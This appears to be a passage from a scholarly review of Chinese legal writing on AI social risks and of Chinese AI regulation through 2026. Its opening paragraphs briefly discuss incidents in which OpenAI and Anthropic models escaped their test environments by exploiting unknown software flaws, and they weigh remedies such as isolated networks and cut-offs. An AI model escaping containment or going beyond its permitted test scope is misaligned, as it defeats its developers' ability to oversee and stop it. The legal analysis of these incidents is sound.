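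The incidents count most strongly against Lin's proposal to leave research largely to scientific autonomy and internal ethics. Ding's exception for major public safety might cover them, but a scheme built around the users of AI is of little help when the only user is the developer. Liu is still right that nobody needs to treat the agents as legal persons, because a court can ask whether OpenAI and Anthropic took reasonable care. Sun's description fits best, since the models could find unknown flaws in software but lacked the judgment to stay within the test. Weng's independent cut-off is the most direct remedy, if someone notices the escape in time.

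Ma's proposals would have had mixed success. A prior review for malicious code would probably have found nothing, because the companies had not programmed these attacks. A design standard for isolated test networks could have caught Anthropic's misconfiguration before any model ran. But Ma did not say whether a laboratory counts as a high-risk field.

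## The article's influence on Chinese scholarship and its relation to Chinese rules

A search found only one work that cites Ma's article on social risks, Wang Yi's 2026 article on trust. Wang takes a general premise about risk from it, but no remedy or list of risks. The search found no dated citation count. There may be many more citing works, because Chinese scholars usually get citation counts from CNKI, a subscription database that open web searches barely cover.

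### Related work that does not cite Ma

*Legal Regulation of Algorithms From the Perspective of Interpretability* (Cai and Ji, 2020) does not cite Ma's article, although it discusses the social risks of algorithms and cites four other articles from the same journal, including Wu Handong's. Cai and Ji also work in Xi'an, where Ma's article was published.

Wang Yanyu (2020), a historian of science, does not cite Ma's article either in *人工智能风险研究* (Artificial Intelligence Risk Research), which came out of a project on the social risks of science and technology. This omission means less, because Wang Yanyu's overview of Chinese research seems to have covered only the newest literature. All nine works in it date from 2019 or 2020.

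Cai and Ji still reach conclusions close to those in Ma's essay on legal change. They complain that the law treats technology as neutral and applies only after someone has misused it. In their view, some algorithms are opaque because a company keeps them secret, as with COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Disclosure duties and changes to trade-secret law could address that secrecy. The opacity of a neural network is harder to address, because the network forms its own rules during training and even its inventor may be unable to explain them.

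Cai and Ji would therefore make explainability a condition for entering the market. A special department under the industry ministry would check whether a developer can explain how its algorithm makes decisions. The developer would disclose the factors and their weights but not the source code. A company that sold an unexplainable algorithm without a licence would be fined, and would be blacklisted for five years if it had not withdrawn the product three months later. Victims would not have to prove that the developer was at fault.

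Cai and Ji's rule is much stricter than Ma's proposal to review robots' programs in advance. Today it would bar large language models from most decisions about personal or property rights, because nobody can fully explain how these models reach an answer. Cai and Ji allow an exception for commercial uses if the customer agrees, but customers who would otherwise have to go without the service would probably agree.

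The overlap is not evidence of borrowing from Ma. Cai and Ji credit the right to an explanation to Zhang Linghan and the call for special robot legislation to Wu, and they base their scheme on risk society theory, which any scholar could have used. Wang Yanyu means something different by "social risk" than Ma, who worried more about lawful businesses. Wang's examples are mostly crimes, such as a 2019 case in which fraudsters imitated a German chief executive's voice to get money out of a British subsidiary.

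Liu Yanhong also does not cite Ma, but raises another objection to his prediction about robots. Liu argues that a legal subject needs duties as well as rights, and a robot owns nothing it could use to pay damages. Compulsory insurance would not help, because the money would still come from people.

### From social risk to digital human rights

In 2019 Ma argued in 中国法学 (China Legal Science) that digital technology had opened a fourth generation of human rights. Jurists often count civil and political rights as the first generation, economic and social rights as the second, and collective rights, such as the right to development, as the third. A 2021 literature review by Southeast University's human rights institute, *国内外“数字人权的基本理论问题”学术动态*, found that earlier Chinese writers had mostly treated online rights as ordinary rights that people exercise through a computer. Supporters of a fourth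 generation think the information revolution has changed what human rights are.

Ma developed the idea in *数字公民的身份确认及权利保障* (2023), an article on the identity and rights of digital citizens. A digital citizen is the digital counterpart of a natural person, with a citizen's status, rights and duties in online public life. Ma argues that technology has empowered those who run the systems more than it has empowered ordinary people. He says that platforms marginalise citizens, algorithms make decisions without them, and people who lack digital skills can do less than before. He calls for legal recognition of digital citizenship, more democratic participation and better digital education. Ma and Gong Nan (2024) wrote about the subject for Russian readers in *Формирование идентичности и защита прав цифрового гражданина в цифровом обществе*, published in St Petersburg University's law journal.

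Much of this was already in the 2018 essay on legal change, including the idea that people live in physical and virtual spaces at once and the complaint that they cannot influence the systems that assess them. Ma's emphasis has since moved from risks to rights. In 2018 he expected new rights to be one of several changes in the law, and by 2023 they were central to his argument. He had described the digital divide as a cause of social division, and he later treated it as a reason some citizens cannot use their rights.

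Ma's summary of the 2023 article does not mention robots with legal personality. He puts people first (以人为本), which fits badly with his earlier prediction, but an article about citizens need not discuss robots, so this is not quite a retraction. The remedies he summarises also omit audits and prior review, although an audit would help his ride-hailing passenger more than recognition as a digital citizen would.

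Liu Zhiqiang (2021) directly criticizes the fourth-generation thesis in *论“数字人权”不构成第四代人权* (Why "Digital Human Rights" Are Not a Fourth Generation of Human Rights), arguing that rights over personal data fit within the existing three generations. China's Civil Code already protects many of these rights by letting people consult, copy, correct and delete their personal information. Liu Zhiqiang also finds no basis for digital human rights in the constitution and doubts that they meet the minimum that human dignity requires. This criticism does not undermine most of Ma's practical demands, because a right can be useful without being a human right.

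In *数字人权再反思* (Rethinking Digital Human Rights), Wu Dezhi (2024) disputes Ma's account of history more than his aims. Wu starts from the sociological view that modern society consists of separate systems, such as the economy, politics and law, each working by its own logic. Wu thinks digital technology has strengthened this structure without replacing it, so there is no new kind of society to produce a new generation of rights. In Wu's view, digital human rights are still useful for stopping one system from using technology to take over another, or to intrude on a person's body and mind.

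Critics responded to the fourth-generation thesis in leading law journals within a few years, but there is no comparable evidence that the article on social risks started a debate.

### The 2019 guidelines

In August 2019 the World AI Conference in Shanghai issued non-binding guidelines on AI security and the rule of law. According to CSET's translation, *AI Security and Rule of Law Guidelines* (2020), the drafters wanted to anticipate and control the security risks of AI. They planned to focus on a few issues each year and vary policy by type of problem. For 2019 they chose algorithms, data, intellectual property, society and employment, and legal liability.

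The precautionary element is the aim of anticipating risks before they cause harm. The State Council's 2017 Development Plan is a likelier source for the guidelines than Ma's essay, although the essay covers most of the same topics and Ma taught in Shanghai, where the conference is held. Like the guidelines, the Plan describes AI as a disruptive technology and raises concerns about jobs. It had also set the goal of being able to assess and control AI safety by 2025. The drafters could have written the guidelines from the Plan without drawing on legal scholarship.

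### Recommendation algorithms and generative AI

Binding rules followed in the Personal Information Protection Law of 2021, which requires transparency when a company uses personal information to make automated decisions. People can demand an explanation if a decision seriously affects their rights. An Jincheng (2023), in *算法透明层次论* (On the Levels of Algorithmic Transparency), considers the provision too general to settle the important questions. Because the existing rules are inconsistent about how binding transparency should be, An wants several levels of duty, from flexible norms to strict ones.

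Four government bodies, led by the Cyberspace Administration of China, then issued joint provisions on recommendation algorithms, which took effect in March 2022. Providers must review their algorithms regularly. Regulators grade services by criteria including the number of users, the sensitivity of the data and how far the service intervenes in users' behaviour. If a service can influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must undergo a security assessment and register the algorithm within ten working days of launch.

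This is risk-based regulation, but it uses a threshold that is not in Ma's essay. Ma was concerned with economic division, which is a different danger from influence over public opinion. An app might overcharge millions of people without being able to mobilise them. The provisions deal with overcharging separately by banning unreasonable price differences based on a customer's preferences or buying habits, which would help the ride-hailing passenger Ma describes.

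The ban is the part of later law that most closely matches Ma's complaints, but others made them too. Cai and Ji cite a 2018 article by Zou and Liu on how consumer law should treat the same practice, which Chinese newspapers were also covering that year. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which Ma was following, is an obvious model for the right to an explanation.

The Interim Measures for generative AI services took effect in August 2023. An April draft would have required a security assessment before any such service opened to the public. The final version requires one only for services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people, and commits regulators to supervise services by category and grade. It also exempts companies and research institutions that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. An agent that escaped from a Chinese laboratory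 could therefore raise the same difficulty under these rules as the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents did under the EU's AI Act.

In the first article of each document, the regulators name the laws they relied on, including those on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. Chinese rules do not normally cite scholars, so the lack of a reference to Ma is only weak evidence that his article had no influence. Evidence of a link would have to come from drafting records or from someone who took part in the drafting.

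Foreign law is a better-documented influence on the wider debate. In a chapter of *The Cambridge Handbook of Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, Shen Weixing and Liu Yun discuss the draft rules on recommendation algorithms and suggest that the EU's proposed AI Act could inspire future Chinese regulation. Other Chinese writers also favoured grading. CSIS, an American think tank, has translated an argument for matching the supervision of algorithms to the type and severity of the harm they cause. Regulators in the early 2020s could have found the idea in many places.

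### Scholars' drafts of an AI law

In August 2023 a team led by Zhou Hui at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published the first version of its Model AI Law, a model statute drafted by scholars that has no legal force. Its main precautionary measure is a negative list. Developers and providers would need a licence for any AI on the list but would only have to register other AI.

This is closer to Zhang and Li's 2018 proposal than to anything in Ma's essay, though Zhang and Li would not have required even registration for unlisted uses. Zhou's team could have got the idea without reading Zhang and Li, since Chinese regulators already used negative lists to control foreign investment.

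A second group, including Zhang Linghan, published a draft in March 2024. The draft would impose extra duties on "critical" AI, which includes systems that seriously affect people's lives or freedom and foundation models above a certain size. Including large models addresses a risk that depends on what a system can do as well as where people use it. Ma's article predates such models and has no equivalent category.

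The editors who introduced the 2024 symposium by Yang, Zhang and colleagues thought these drafts had helped make support for an AI law the mainstream academic position, although scholars still disagreed about the law's aims, structure and detailed rules. The contributors' universities included Ma's and the one that publishes 法律科学, so some contributors probably knew his work, but their affiliations do not make it likely that they used it.

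### National legislation in late 2026

The government has moved more slowly than the scholars. The State Council included a draft AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but not for 2025. Legislators instead added a provision on AI to the Cybersecurity Law. The provision, in force since January 2026, supports research and calls for risk monitoring, risk assessment and safety supervision. It is a short policy statement with no risk scale.

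Interest in a full statute revived in 2026. Sun Xiaoxia wrote in June that China had committed to moving ahead with drafting, and China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026) reported in July that the country intended to speed up AI legislation. As of early December, China still had no general AI law. On 6 November, the national legislature's standing committee passed laws on cross-border corruption, public-interest litigation and Antarctica, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Its only decision on AI that day was to ratify an agreement setting up a World AI Cooperation Organization, which is more a matter of diplomacy than of domestic regulation.

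AI rules are also entering the statutes of particular sectors. Xinhua's *China mulls road safety law revisions, law against cross-border corruption* (2026) describes a draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law, submitted in August, with a separate chapter on autonomous vehicles. This fits Zhou Hanhua's advice to amend existing law in small steps and Ding Xiaodong's preference for rules that vary by setting. At the same session, legislators considered a banking bill that would sort banks into classes and tiers for supervision. Graded supervision is an ordinary technique in Chinese law, so the influence of Ma's article or EU rules isn't needed to explain its appearance in an AI rule.
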